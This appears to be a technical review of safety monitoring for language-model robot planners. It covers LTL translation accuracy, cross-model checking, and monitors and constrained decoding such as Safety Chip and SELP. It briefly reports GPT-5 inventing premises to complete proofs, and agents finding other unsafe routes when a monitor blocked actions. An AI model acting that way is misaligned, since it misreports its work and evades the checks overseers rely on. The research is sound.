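A translation counts as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the original formula. Bayat and colleagues tested five models with and without six solved examples in the prompt. They also ran the models on the requirements from VLTL, a 2025 benchmark built from 43 formula templates.

| Model | Random formulas, no examples | Random formulas, six examples | VLTL, no examples | VLTL, six examples |
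|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues measured complexity by the number of operators and propositions in the formula, how deeply the temporal operators are nested, and the size of the Büchi automaton. They used logistic regression to estimate how each measure affects the odds of a correct translation with the others held fixed. The next table starts from a translation with a 67% chance of being correct and raises one measure at a time by one standard deviation.

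| Measure that rises | Estimated coefficient | New chance of a correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the automaton | −0.815 | 47% |
| Size of the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark | −0.438 | 56% |
| Nesting of temporal operators | −0.257 | 61% |
| Length of the English sentence | −0.090 | 65% |

Sentence length by itself has little effect on translation accuracy. A short sentence with three nested conditions may be harder to translate than a long list of rooms to avoid.

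The hospital's rules are simple by this standard. `G ¬operating_room` has three parts (two operators and a proposition) and the delivery rule has five, while the largest formula in the benchmark has 80. Models should therefore do better on such rules than the averages suggest, at least when the sentence spells out its logic, as the benchmark's sentences do because they all started as formulas. A random formula might require that "p holds exactly when q eventually holds, until r always holds". Ward managers don't write like that. They leave out conditions they consider obvious, and random formulas can't test how a model handles those omissions. The benchmark also has no weak until. Every reference formula for "until" uses U, so a model that reads the word in its looser everyday sense is marked wrong.

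Some apparent translation errors were errors in the test. Rewriting 29.3% of the paraphrases raised the average score by 9.3 percentage points without examples and by 10.7 points with them. The review that selected them missed any misleading paraphrase that at least one model happened to translate as intended, so the corrected scores may still be a little too low.

For a test closer to robotics, Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions that a wheeled vehicle could visit. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of these instructions correctly. Of the correct translations that the planning software supported, 97.3% produced a controller, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas.

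### Why VLTL reported 95–100%

Bayat and colleagues cite accuracies of about 95% to 100% from VLTL's own evaluation. VLTL's examples come from 43 templates, which are filled in with different propositions and then paraphrased. A model that can translate a template will probably get most of its variants right, so thousands of correct answers may show only that the model can translate a few dozen patterns.

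The small number of patterns cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the five models scored only 62% to 76% on VLTL's requirements when Bayat and colleagues tested them. The prompt, the wording of the sentences or the scoring presumably differed too. These scores also rest on only 42 formulas, of which each model translated 26 to 32 correctly. One formula therefore changes a score by 2.4 points, and GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by only two formulas when neither was given examples.

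### Sentences that people wrote

Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from seven real software specifications and asked six models to translate each one five times, which gave 450 formulas. The prompt contained two examples, and the models had to define their own propositions. About three quarters of the formulas were correct, ranging from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The researchers checked the formulas by hand and counted the errors in the incorrect ones, allowing more than one per formula.

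| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| Badly formulated proposition | 29 |
| Formula can be true although the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Missing temporal operator | 18 |
| Proposition defined but never used | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| Implication that the requirement does not contain | 7 |
| Wrong use of an operator | 6 |
| Invalid syntax | 2 |

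Only 2 of the 137 errors would stop a parser. Some of the others might never affect a robot. For instance, an unused proposition doesn't change the formula's meaning. But a negative proposition can cause problems later. If a model defines both `door_open` and `door_closed`, a checker treats them as independent and allows a trace in which both are true.

How hard a requirement looked was a poor predictor of how often the models failed. They correctly translated one requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated "hard" in all 30 attempts. That requirement describes a failed connection, a retry and the conditions for giving up, in that order, and the formula follows the sentence almost phrase by phrase. The models correctly translated the override requirement, rated "medium", in only 5 of 30 attempts. Another short requirement allows only the person who started a call to talk and everyone else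 only to listen. For that one, 27% of the formulas were correct, and many covered the talking or the listening but not both.

Permissions are awkward to express in LTL in general. The logic describes what happens along a trace, so a "may" has to become a proposition such as `lift_allowed`, and the formula must specify when that proposition is true and when it is false.

Repeated attempts helped with most requirements, but four of the six models never translated the override requirement correctly in five tries. For those four, voting among each model's own formulas could not have produced a correct translation.

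Earlier results on aerospace requirements were much worse. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems, one that points the craft or its solar panels at the sun and one that manages propulsion. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated 49 of them correctly without examples. About 100 of its formulas were well-formed, so roughly half of those had the wrong meaning. The model found 98.5% of the atomic propositions, the basic facts in each requirement, but often combined them wrongly.

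These sentences averaged 44 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 in the academic test sets Ma and colleagues used. At least two layers of nested logic appeared in 63% of them, compared with 10% in the test sets. In Ma and colleagues' system, Req2LTL, the model breaks each sentence into a tree of conditions and time scopes, and a program converts the tree into temporal logic by fixed rules. With GPT-4o, the system translated 88.4% of the sentences correctly. The errors came mostly from vague wording. For example, the model translated an instruction to act "as soon as possible" as "eventually", when the experts wanted "at the next step".

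The experts' formulas are also open to question, and at least one of GPT-4o's 63 failures is open to dispute as a result. Under one requirement, the spacecraft must use a weighted average of the angles from two navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. The reference formula has the form `G (dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))`. Because it uses the strong until, a spacecraft that keeps using both modules and never regains GPS violates it, which the English sentence doesn't seem to require. GPT-4o wrote `G ((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)`, which Ma and colleagues count as wrong. If the spacecraft stays in dual mode until one of the two events happens, this formula accepts the same traces as the reference formula would with the weak until, W, in place of U.

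Andresel and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error rate comes from such disputes. They ran LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B on 36 sentences that the makers of another tool, nl2spec, had selected as hard. They scored the results both strictly, accepting only the expert's reading, and leniently, also accepting other plausible readings. They then removed the examples in LTLGuard's collection that resembled the test sentences and repeated the test.

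| LTLGuard's collection | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| includes examples similar to the test sentences | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| excludes them | 50.0% | 63.9% |

Without the similar examples, 18 of the 36 translations failed the strict test, but 5 of those 18 were defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. One of the 36 English sentences is incomprehensible. A hospital would get the higher score, the one with similar examples, only if its collection of examples already covered the kinds of rules it writes.

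On a separate set of 70 common requirements, the best version of LTLGuard raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 68.5% to 78.6% and that of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 7.1% to 40.0%. But when Andresel and colleagues added only the grammar and constrained decoding to a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share of correct formulas fell from 31.4% to 27.1%, even though the share of well-formed ones rose from 51.4% to 85.7%. Formulas that parsed but had the wrong meaning rose from 20% to 59% of the output.

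### Can a person catch the errors?

Yang and colleagues leave the last check to a person who knows LTL. They cite a finding by Greenman and colleagues that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. That is a good reason to let the model write the first draft, but it doesn't give an error rate for the checking. An unwanted U is easy to miss in the pie formula because every symbol in the formula corresponds to a word in the sentence.

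The tool nl2spec, which Cosler and colleagues presented in 2023, gives the person smaller pieces to check. Alongside the formula, the language model lists which phrase became which part of it. If the model translated "before disinfecting" with U, the user can correct that one entry, and the model generates the formula again. Andresel and colleagues reproduce nl2spec's results on the 36 hard sentences:

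| Model | First attempt | With examples from the same domain | With a user's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44.4% | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.3% | 47.2% | 58.3% |

With Codex, the user's corrections raised the number of correct translations from 16 to 31. With GPT-3.5, 15 of the 36 translations were still wrong after the user had helped. Both models are now several generations old.

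These figures apply only if the checker knows what the sentence means and can recognise a wrong piece of a formula. A hospital may have nurses who understand the sentence and engineers who can check the formula, but nobody who can do both. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving non-experts a written explanation from the model and a timeline picture of the formula. They found the explanations useful in their own checking but did not test whether non-experts catch more errors with them.

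Ma and colleagues report that experts corrected all 13 of Req2LTL's wrong formulas within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. This shows that known errors are quick to repair, but it doesn't show how many of the 13 an engineer would have noticed among 112 formulas without a reference to compare them with.

### What agreement between models proves

A farm has even fewer logicians than a hospital. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, describe a planner for agricultural robots that checks itself without any human help. It works as follows:

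1. The farmer describes a mission in English.
2. One language-model agent writes the plan and another writes an LTL formula for the same mission. Neither receives the other's work.
3. The system compares how many tasks each agent has found and asks for a new attempt if the numbers differ.
4. A program generates a few example traces that satisfy the formula. A third model, the arbiter, decides whether they match the farmer's description.
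5. If the arbiter approves, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the formula. If the plan fails, the system blames the plan and has it rewritten.

Both writing agents run on Claude Sonnet 4, and the arbiter runs on GPT-5. Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. The system recorded 16 conflicts between the plan, the formula and the arbiter, and resolved 10 of them. It catches some mistakes that a single agent would have passed on to the robot.

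As with SELP's votes, the agents' agreement is weaker evidence of a correct reading if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each agent misreads 20% of missions, and each mission has only one possible misreading. If the agents err independently, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, the reading is correct 94% of the time. If half of each agent's misreadings come from missions that both always misread, and the rest are independent, the figure drops to 86%. If every misreading is shared, the agents always agree and are right 80% of the time, the same as one agent alone.

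Two copies of the same model that read the same sentence are unlikely to err independently. Zuzuárregui and Carpin don't let the copies exchange information, because even trivial information passed between them introduced bias. This prevents one copy from imitating the other, but it cannot remove tendencies that both learned in the same training.

The arbiter comes from a different company, which should help, but it is given only traces that the formula accepts. It may catch a formula that is too lenient, because one of these traces may show something the farmer would never want. It may miss one that is too strict, because the acceptable plans that the formula rules out are not among the traces. The arbiter would probably accept the strong until in the pie rule, since a robot that puts the fish away and then takes the pie behaves as it should.

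The arbiter also has no more information than the other agents about what the farmer meant. One mission asked for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two readings taken between the trees. The arbiter rejected the first formula, and the agent wrote another that all three models accepted. That formula captured one interpretation, but only the farmer could have confirmed that it was the intended one.

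*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studied a similar two-stage process for logic puzzles, using first-order logic without time. A language model first translated the premises, then had to prove the conclusion from that fixed translation. When GPT-5 could not find a proof, it sometimes added an invented premise at the second stage, in 107 of 909 attempts. A program can detect this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises this way. Its errors were mistranslations at the first stage, which the comparison did not detect because the second stage used the same mistranslated premises. A model acting as judge also missed errors. In one problem, it did not flag DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

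One of the farm missions shows that an error can pass even when all the models agree. A farmer with a two-acre plot asked the robot to plant 300 feet of long beans, skip a row and plant bitter melon. The system scored five successes out of five. Zuzuárregui and Carpin later report that a farmer had asked for 300 feet of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, which is 1.8 acres and so apparently the same plot. The robot would have driven out of the field, although the agents had its dimensions. The formula presumably contained the planting steps, and the plan matched them. To catch the error, the formula would have needed another condition, such as `in_field U finished`, but the farmer had not mentioned the edge of the field.

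## How does a monitor stop a bad step and get the model to replan?

Once an engineer has confirmed that every formula matches what the hospital meant, a monitor can block forbidden actions. The robot still has to deliver the medicine, so the system must also get the language model to propose a better action. Safety Chip, the 2023 system by Yang and colleagues, does this by sending the model an explanation each time the monitor rejects an action.

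### One action at a time

On the hospital robot, Safety Chip would work as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a program joins the rule formulas with "and" into a single formula, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, and builds an automaton from it.
2. The language model proposes the next action. Suppose the robot has just picked up the medicine and the model proposes "go to ward".
3. The system predicts how the propositions would change during the action. Here `ward` would become true while `disinfected` is still false.
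4. The monitor runs the automaton through these changes. It accepts the action if an accepting state is still reachable afterwards. "Go to ward" leads to the trap state, so the monitor rejects it before the robot moves.
5. A second prompt asks a language model to explain the rejection. This prompt contains the rules in English, the actions accepted so far, the rejected action, and the truth value of every proposition before and after each of them.
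6. The system adds the explanation to the planner's prompt and asks for the action again.

Yang and colleagues explain the last two steps in terms of probability. The model draws its next action *tᵢ* from a distribution P(tᵢ | l, Tᵢ₋₁), where *l* is the information in the prompt and *Tᵢ₋₁* is the list of earlier actions. A rejection alone changes neither *l* nor *Tᵢ₋₁*, so the model would probably propose the same action or a similar one. Adding the explanation *e* gives a new distribution, P(tᵢ | l, Tᵢ₋₁, e), in which permitted actions should be more likely.

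The language model only writes the explanation, and the automaton determines whether an action breaks a rule. A poor explanation can therefore waste attempts but cannot get a forbidden action accepted. Each rejection requires at least two more calls to a language model, one for the explanation and one for the new action. SELP avoids these calls by restricting the model's output during generation.

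A single command can change the propositions several times. In one of the real-robot tasks, the command to walk from the bookshelf to the bedside table took the robot past a lamp and through the hallway, and the monitor read seven sets of propositions for that command. If it had read only the last set, it would have missed the hallway, which appeared in three of the rules.

### Why "done" needs checking too

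That command comes from the book-delivery task, in which the robot had to follow ten rules. The monitor rejected four of the model's proposals:

| Rejected proposal | Reason | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| walk to the bedside table | the robot must go to the bookshelf first | went to the bookshelf, then to the table |
| grab the book | the coffee machine must be on first | walked to the coffee machine, touched it, came back and took the book |
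| stop, with the book on the shelf | the robot must still visit the television and put the mail on the office table | delivered the mail and visited the television |
| stop | the robot has been in the hallway, so it must visit the statue | went to the statue and stopped |

Safety Chip lets the model stop only if no rule is pending. The test for ordinary actions would have allowed a stop with the book on the shelf and all three visits undone, because the robot could still have made the visits later.

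The robot had crossed the hallway before it picked up the book, so the visit to the statue was already due when the model first tried to stop. The explanation covered only the television and the mail. The model dealt with those, tried to stop again and received a second rejection. The incomplete explanation added a round, but the robot still made the visit.

The monitor's decisions depend heavily on the labels. In the coffee machine example, the rule requires the machine to be switched on, but the model only had the robot touch it. The monitor still let the robot take the book, so the labelling function presumably counted the touch as switching the machine on.

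### What Safety Chip achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with one to five rules per task. The rules in the "Four Room" tests were all about visits to rooms, while the "Mobile Manipulation" tests added rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for all the language-model work.

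The Safety Chip experiments compared three planners. The base planner received no rules. The plain-language planner received the rules in its prompt but no feedback when it broke one. The third was the base planner with Safety Chip. The last two each had an unrevised version and one revised by LTL experts, who corrected the formulas for Safety Chip and reworded the English rules for the plain-language planner.

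A run counted as successful if the robot reached the goal and as safe if it never broke a rule. The published rates do not show how often a run was both, but they limit the range. For example, if 76% of runs succeed and 84% are safe, then between 60% and 76% are both.

| Planner | Four Room: success | Safe | Both | Mobile Manipulation: success | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% | 28–38% | 94% | 30% | 24–30% |
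| Rules in plain language | 100% | 56% | 56% | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| Rules reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 54% | 96% | 62% | 58–62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 60–76% | 88% | 94% | 82–88% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 100% safety rate was almost guaranteed, because the automaton that rejected unsafe actions also defined which runs counted as unsafe, and its labels came straight from the simulator. A lower figure would have indicated a bug. The 98% success rate is more informative because it shows that GPT-4 nearly always found a permitted way to finish. This was easier because every task was possible under its rules, and the prompt contained the correct action sequence for the task without those rules.

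When experts did not check the formulas, mistranslations reduced both safety and success. In the Four Room tests, the share of runs that were both safe and successful may then have been only slightly higher than with plain-language rules. Most of Safety Chip's advantage in those tests depended on the experts' checks.

Safety Chip's planner also received an explanation after every mistake and could try again, whereas the plain-language planner had one chance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the logic and how much from retrying. An experiment could separate these effects by having a language model check each action and send explanations in the same way.

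Yang and colleagues then ran tests on a Spot robot dog in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They used two tasks, ran each twice, and raised the number of rules to ten. If they tried every number from one to ten, each method had 40 runs.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies (the model writes a Python program) | 53% | 55% |
| Rules in plain language | 98% | 34% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

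The methods without a monitor were safe much less often when there were more rules. The plain-language planner was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five, while Code as Policies fell from 70% to 40%. These results are for GPT-4 in 2023, and the experiment assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

### Repairing a whole plan

Safety Chip can only change the next action. If the model instead finishes its plan before the robot moves, the checker returns any failed plan with a counterexample, and the model can also repair early steps. For example, it could have the hospital robot disinfect itself before picking up the medicine.

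A fixed list of actions has only one trace, so the counterexample is easy to extract. For the hospital's bad plan, a useful message would contain the first three positions of the trace, the broken rule and the action that broke it, "go to ward". If a plan fails because it ends too early, the counterexample is the whole trace, and the message must include the rule that is still pending.

A robot program with conditions and loops is harder to check, because it can produce many traces depending on what the sensors detect. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) check all of these traces at once in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*. In one of their examples, a wheeled robot turning right at an intersection must follow the rule `G (pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity)`, which means that whenever there is a pedestrian, the robot must not send a driving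 command at the next step.

1. GPT-4o-mini receives the task and the robot's functions. One function reports whether the robot sees a pedestrian, one sends a driving command and one stops the robot. The model writes a program that uses them.
2. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which shows how its conditions, loops and function calls fit together.
3. Fixed rules turn each part of the tree into a small automaton and join the parts. A program with a structure that the rules don't cover cannot be translated this way.
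4. A second model represents the surroundings. It has one state for every combination of sensor readings and allows a change from any state to any other.
5. A model checker combines the two and searches for a path that breaks the rule.

The fourth step makes the check strict by passing a program only if it is safe whatever the sensors report, since a pedestrian may appear or vanish at any moment. The amount of checking grows quickly, because *n* yes-or-no readings give 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ possible changes. Ten readings already give 1,024 states and more than a million possible changes.

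GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for the turn. The first stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. In the counterexample, a second pedestrian arrived just after the stop. The other program looked again and passed verification.

In another task, a robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and could ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. One program asked each person in turn. The model checker found a case where someone takes the backpack away and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person for a backpack that is no longer there. Yang, Ward and colleagues argue that ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this.

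Systems that repair programs by running them have the opposite strengths. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that inspect a failed grasp in simulation, edit the program and run it again. Running the program can reveal a problem that no proposition covers, such as fingers closing beside the handle. But it reveals the second pedestrian only if one happens to appear, and the repair depends on judging correctly whether the run succeeded. In one benchmark the paper cites, the best of 13 automatic judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

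### From counterexample to better programs

Yang, Ward and colleagues don't send the counterexample straight back to the language model. The user receives it and can add a solved example to the prompt. If the user has no example to offer, the system fine-tunes the model:

1. The model writes several programs for each of many tasks.
2. The model checker tests them all.
3. The system discards the failures and trains the model on the programs that passed.

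Fine-tuning on 100 programs, which took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, raised the share of programs that satisfied the driving rules by over 50% to nearly 100%. Including one solved example in the prompt worked about as well. Fine-tuning also raised the probability of satisfying a rule on two other robots by an average of 30%.

New programs can still fail even when the pass rate is higher, so the system has to check every one. Fine-tuning also reinforces any mistake in the formulas. One of the three driving rules in the paper reads `G (¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop_sign) → X ¬stop)`. Taken literally, it forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign when it sees neither a pedestrian nor a car. That may be a misprint, or the rule may be meant to keep the robot from waiting there forever. If the formula were wrong, training would favour programs that drive past stop signs without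 stopping.

When a language model repairs a controller that has to react to its surroundings, a single trace may not be enough feedback. *INPROVF* (2025) covers a case where the robot's assumptions about its surroundings have failed and it needs new skills. If the proposed skills don't solve the problem, an algorithm computes a counterstrategy, which is a way for the surroundings to stop the robot from meeting its specification whatever it does. The system turns the counterstrategy into a short English message and also reports which skill breaks which safety rule.

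### When safe programs are unsafe together

A long drive might combine many short programs, such as "go straight" and "turn left". To avoid checking every combination, Yang, Ward and colleagues propose to check each program once and then join the safe ones in any order. Their theorem states that the joined program satisfies a safety property under two assumptions:

- Each program satisfies the property on its own.
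- The join is safe. If a trace so far is not a bad prefix, it must not become one when the last set of propositions from the first program and the first set from the second are added to it.

This works for the pedestrian rule because the rule is broken only when there is a pedestrian at one position and a driving command at the next. Any two neighbouring positions are both in the first program, both in the second, or on either side of the join, and the assumptions cover all three cases.

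The theorem fails for some rules that depend on events further back. Suppose the robot may never enter the kitchen once it has been in the isolation room, because it could carry germs there: `G (isolation → G ¬kitchen)`. Program A visits the isolation room and ends in the corridor. Program B starts in the corridor and goes to the kitchen. Each satisfies the rule on its own. The join adds only two positions in the corridor, which cannot turn an acceptable beginning into a bad one, so both assumptions hold. But a robot that runs A and then B enters the kitchen after visiting the isolation room, which breaks the rule. The published proof checks the second program for bad prefixes as if nothing had happened before it.

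A checker can avoid this error by starting each program's check from the automaton state in which the previous program ended. Program A leaves the automaton in a state where the kitchen is forbidden, so checking B from that state exposes the violation. In general, each program has to pass from every state in which an earlier program might end. With ten programs and the five-state automaton for the hospital's first three rules, this takes at most 40 checks, because no program starts from the trap state. Checking every sequence of six programs, with repeats allowed, would take a million.

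### How much should the feedback contain?

The simplest feedback is "rejected". A more detailed message can name the broken rule, give the violating trace or list the allowed actions. Early experiments suggested that the details hardly mattered. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a reliable program checked plans written by GPT-4. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the program reported only whether the plan was valid. It solved 43 when the program also reported either the first error or every error, a difference that could be chance.

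*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) removed the feedback altogether. GPT-4 received the same question repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer, and this worked about as well as telling it what was wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.3, five attempts give an 83% chance of success.

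Repeated attempts help much less when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. For p = 0.02, five attempts give only a 10% chance of success, so feedback has far more room to help. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports a large effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and a solver checked the answers against the machine's safety requirements. After a rejection, the model had up to five more attempts.

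| Feedback after a rejection | Correct at first | Correct after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| "rejected" | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| the violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| the violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

Hall and Eiers's experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of giving the model a counterexample over just asking again. They set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely answer each time, so asking again without new information would mostly produce the same answer. Their counterexample also came close to stating the correct answer. If the model omitted the requirement that an alarm must sound, the counterexample was a state in which the alarm was on. A trace of a robot entering the ward too early shows what went wrong, but the model still has to work out where to send the robot instead.

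*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a list of allowed actions would help a model repair its plan. Two small language models played 50 text-based adventure games, with at most four attempts at a plan for each game.

| Feedback after an invalid plan | Games solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| error message with the position of the bad command | 14 | 8 |
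| position and text of the bad command | 18 | 9 |
| the same, plus up to 12 allowed commands | 35 | 29 |

Formatting the third kind of feedback as labelled data instead of prose made almost no difference. Pointing to the error helped little, but listing the allowed commands more than doubled the number of games solved. Many failures came from commands the game didn't recognise at that point, and the list corrects that mistake.

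A robot monitor could build the same kind of list by testing each available skill on the automaton. After the hospital robot picks up the medicine, the list would include "go to disinfection station" but not "go to ward" or "stop". In a large house the list would need shortening. The Mobile Manipulation tests had 11 kinds of action and about 105 objects, which gives more than 1,100 combinations, most of them permitted but useless.

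Feedback can also work better than retrying when the attempts do vary. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model wrote lists of rules for moving through random grids. Under the same limits on attempts, feedback from the verifier raised verified coverage of new grids by about 14 percentage points compared with starting afresh each time. The system's separate repair step helped some models but not others. None of these experiments used a robot with temporal rules, so they don't show which message works best for such a robot.

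### Why the loop may not end

A step that satisfies one rule can break another. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a robot on its way to the toilet had to enter the living room before the bathroom, and the bedroom before the living room. The model first proposed the bathroom. The monitor rejected it and explained only the living-room rule, so the model proposed the living room, which the monitor also rejected. It accepted the third proposal, the bedroom. If ten such rules were chained together and each explanation covered only one, the model could need ten corrections before the robot takes a step.

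When a model rewrites a whole plan, it can alternate between two mistakes. For instance, it may send the robot to the disinfection station through the operating room, then drop the station to avoid the operating room, then add the station back by the same route. The checker therefore has to test every rule after each repair, including those the previous plan satisfied. Showing the model its earlier attempts also helps. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), a language model writes code to guide a planning program, and the repair prompt includes every previous version of the code and the reason it failed.

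Sometimes no correction exists. Rule ten in the book-delivery task allowed at most three visits to the hallway. Suppose the robot has used all three, still has to visit the statue, and can reach it only through the hallway. The monitor must reject every route to the statue and must also reject "stop". A monitor that checks only the automaton would have allowed the third visit.

The loop can also run forever without any rejections. A model might keep sending the robot back and forth between the kitchen and the office. Every step is legal and the robot can still visit the statue later, so the monitor never rejects one. A system therefore needs a limit on accepted actions as well as on rejected ones. Yang and colleagues don't describe either limit.

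Removing each rejected action from the options at that step would at least prevent the model from repeating it. Because the list of skills is finite, the system would eventually find a permitted action or run out of options. But each step has more than 1,100 combinations, so in practice the system would need a much lower limit on attempts.

More attempts may add little. Ray and Goyal gave both models up to eight attempts on 15 of the games. With bare error messages, neither model solved more games with eight attempts than with four.

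Even when a monitor blocks most unsafe actions, the agent may fail to complete its task safely. Dantas and colleagues report a study of language-model agents that handled customer transactions. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study of software agents, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

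### When the attempts run out

If the robot has not moved yet, the system can refuse the task and report the rule that caused the last rejection. It should never carry out the latest plan just because it was the best of several that failed, and it should treat a check that times out as a failed check.

Refusing is harder once the robot is moving. Safety Chip stops the robot when it is about to enter an unsafe state, and in three tests with contradictory commands it aborted without entering one. Stopping keeps the robot out of the operating room, but it doesn't complete a task the rules require. A robot that halts in the corridor with a patient's medicine has broken the delivery rule, and a log that records this as a safe stop would be misleading.

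Before abandoning the task, the system can try to synthesise a plan without the language model. If an exhaustive search finds no plan, re-prompting the model won't help unless the rules, the task or the situation changes, and the system can report this to the staff.

For some rules, a search at that point comes too late. Once the robot has used its last visit to the hallway, no algorithm can get it to the statue. The system can prevent this by running the same search before it accepts each action. With this check, for example, the robot leaves the medicine in the pharmacy if the disinfection station is out of order, and someone else can collect it.

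## Can the rules be built into the way the model writes its plan?

Safety Chip prompts the model for a new action after each rejection. SELP, the planner by Wu and colleagues, instead uses constrained decoding, which keeps forbidden actions out of the plan as the model writes it.

### Removing the forbidden action

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and a program draws one of them. SELP first translates the task and its rules into a single formula, chosen by vote, and builds an automaton from it. Wu and colleagues then repeat four steps for each action in the plan:

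1. The model receives a description of the surroundings, the task and the actions chosen so far. It writes an action *aᵢ*, such as "Goto A_landmark".
2. A program moves the automaton from its current state *qᵢ₋₁* to the next state, qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), where δ is the automaton's transition function.
3. The program checks whether any path leads from *qᵢ* to an accepting state. If one does, the action joins the plan.
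4. If none does, *qᵢ* is a dead state. The program sets the probability of that action to zero, scales up the others so that they add up to 1, and draws again.

In Wu and colleagues' example, a robot has to visit seven landmarks but must not visit A before B. The model has written "Goto" and now needs a landmark:

| Next token | Original probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| A_landmark | 0.75 | 0 |
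| B_landmark | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| D_landmark | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| all others together | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Removing A leaves a total probability of 0.25, so the program divides each remaining probability by 0.25. B and D each become four times as likely, so B is still almost five times as likely as D. The mask removes A but provides no information about which of the other landmarks is the better choice.

This method needs access to the model's token probabilities. SELP therefore uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

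### Catching a violation early

The check in step 3 can reject an action long before the robot would visibly break a rule. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a drone has to visit seven rooms under five rules. One rule allows the drone to visit either the purple room or the blue room after the green room, but not both.

Without a mask, GPT-4 planned this route: yellow, red, green, purple, black, white, orange, blue. The drone would break the green-room rule only at the last stop, but from the third stop it could no longer avoid doing so, because it still had to visit both purple and blue. An automaton built from the correct formula enters a dead state at "Goto green_room", so the mask removes that action. In SELP's plan, the drone visited the purple room before the green one and the blue room last.

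These automata are much larger than the five-state automaton for the hospital's rules. In the drone tests they had 354 states and about 21,200 transitions on average.

### How well SELP plans

Wu and colleagues tested SELP in simulation on 500 drone tasks and 500 tasks in which a robot arm sorted blocks into boxes. Each task had one to five rules and a layout not in the training data. The planner was Llama2-7b, a model from 2023, fine-tuned on about 37,000 pairs of commands and plans for the drone and 29,000 for the arm. A program produced the training plans by searching the automaton for sequences that satisfied the formula, simulating them and keeping the fastest.

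A plan counted as safe only if it satisfied the whole specification, including the task.

| Method | Safe drone plans | Safe tabletop plans | Planning time, drone | Planning time, tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with three solved examples | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2.2 s | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6% | 74.0% | 140.7 s | 138.5 s |
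| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s | 7.6 s |

The search failed only when it exceeded its limit of 300 seconds per task, and every plan it finished was safe. SELP's advantages over it are therefore speed and better routes. The drone took 31% longer to carry out the plans found by search, because the search ignored distances.

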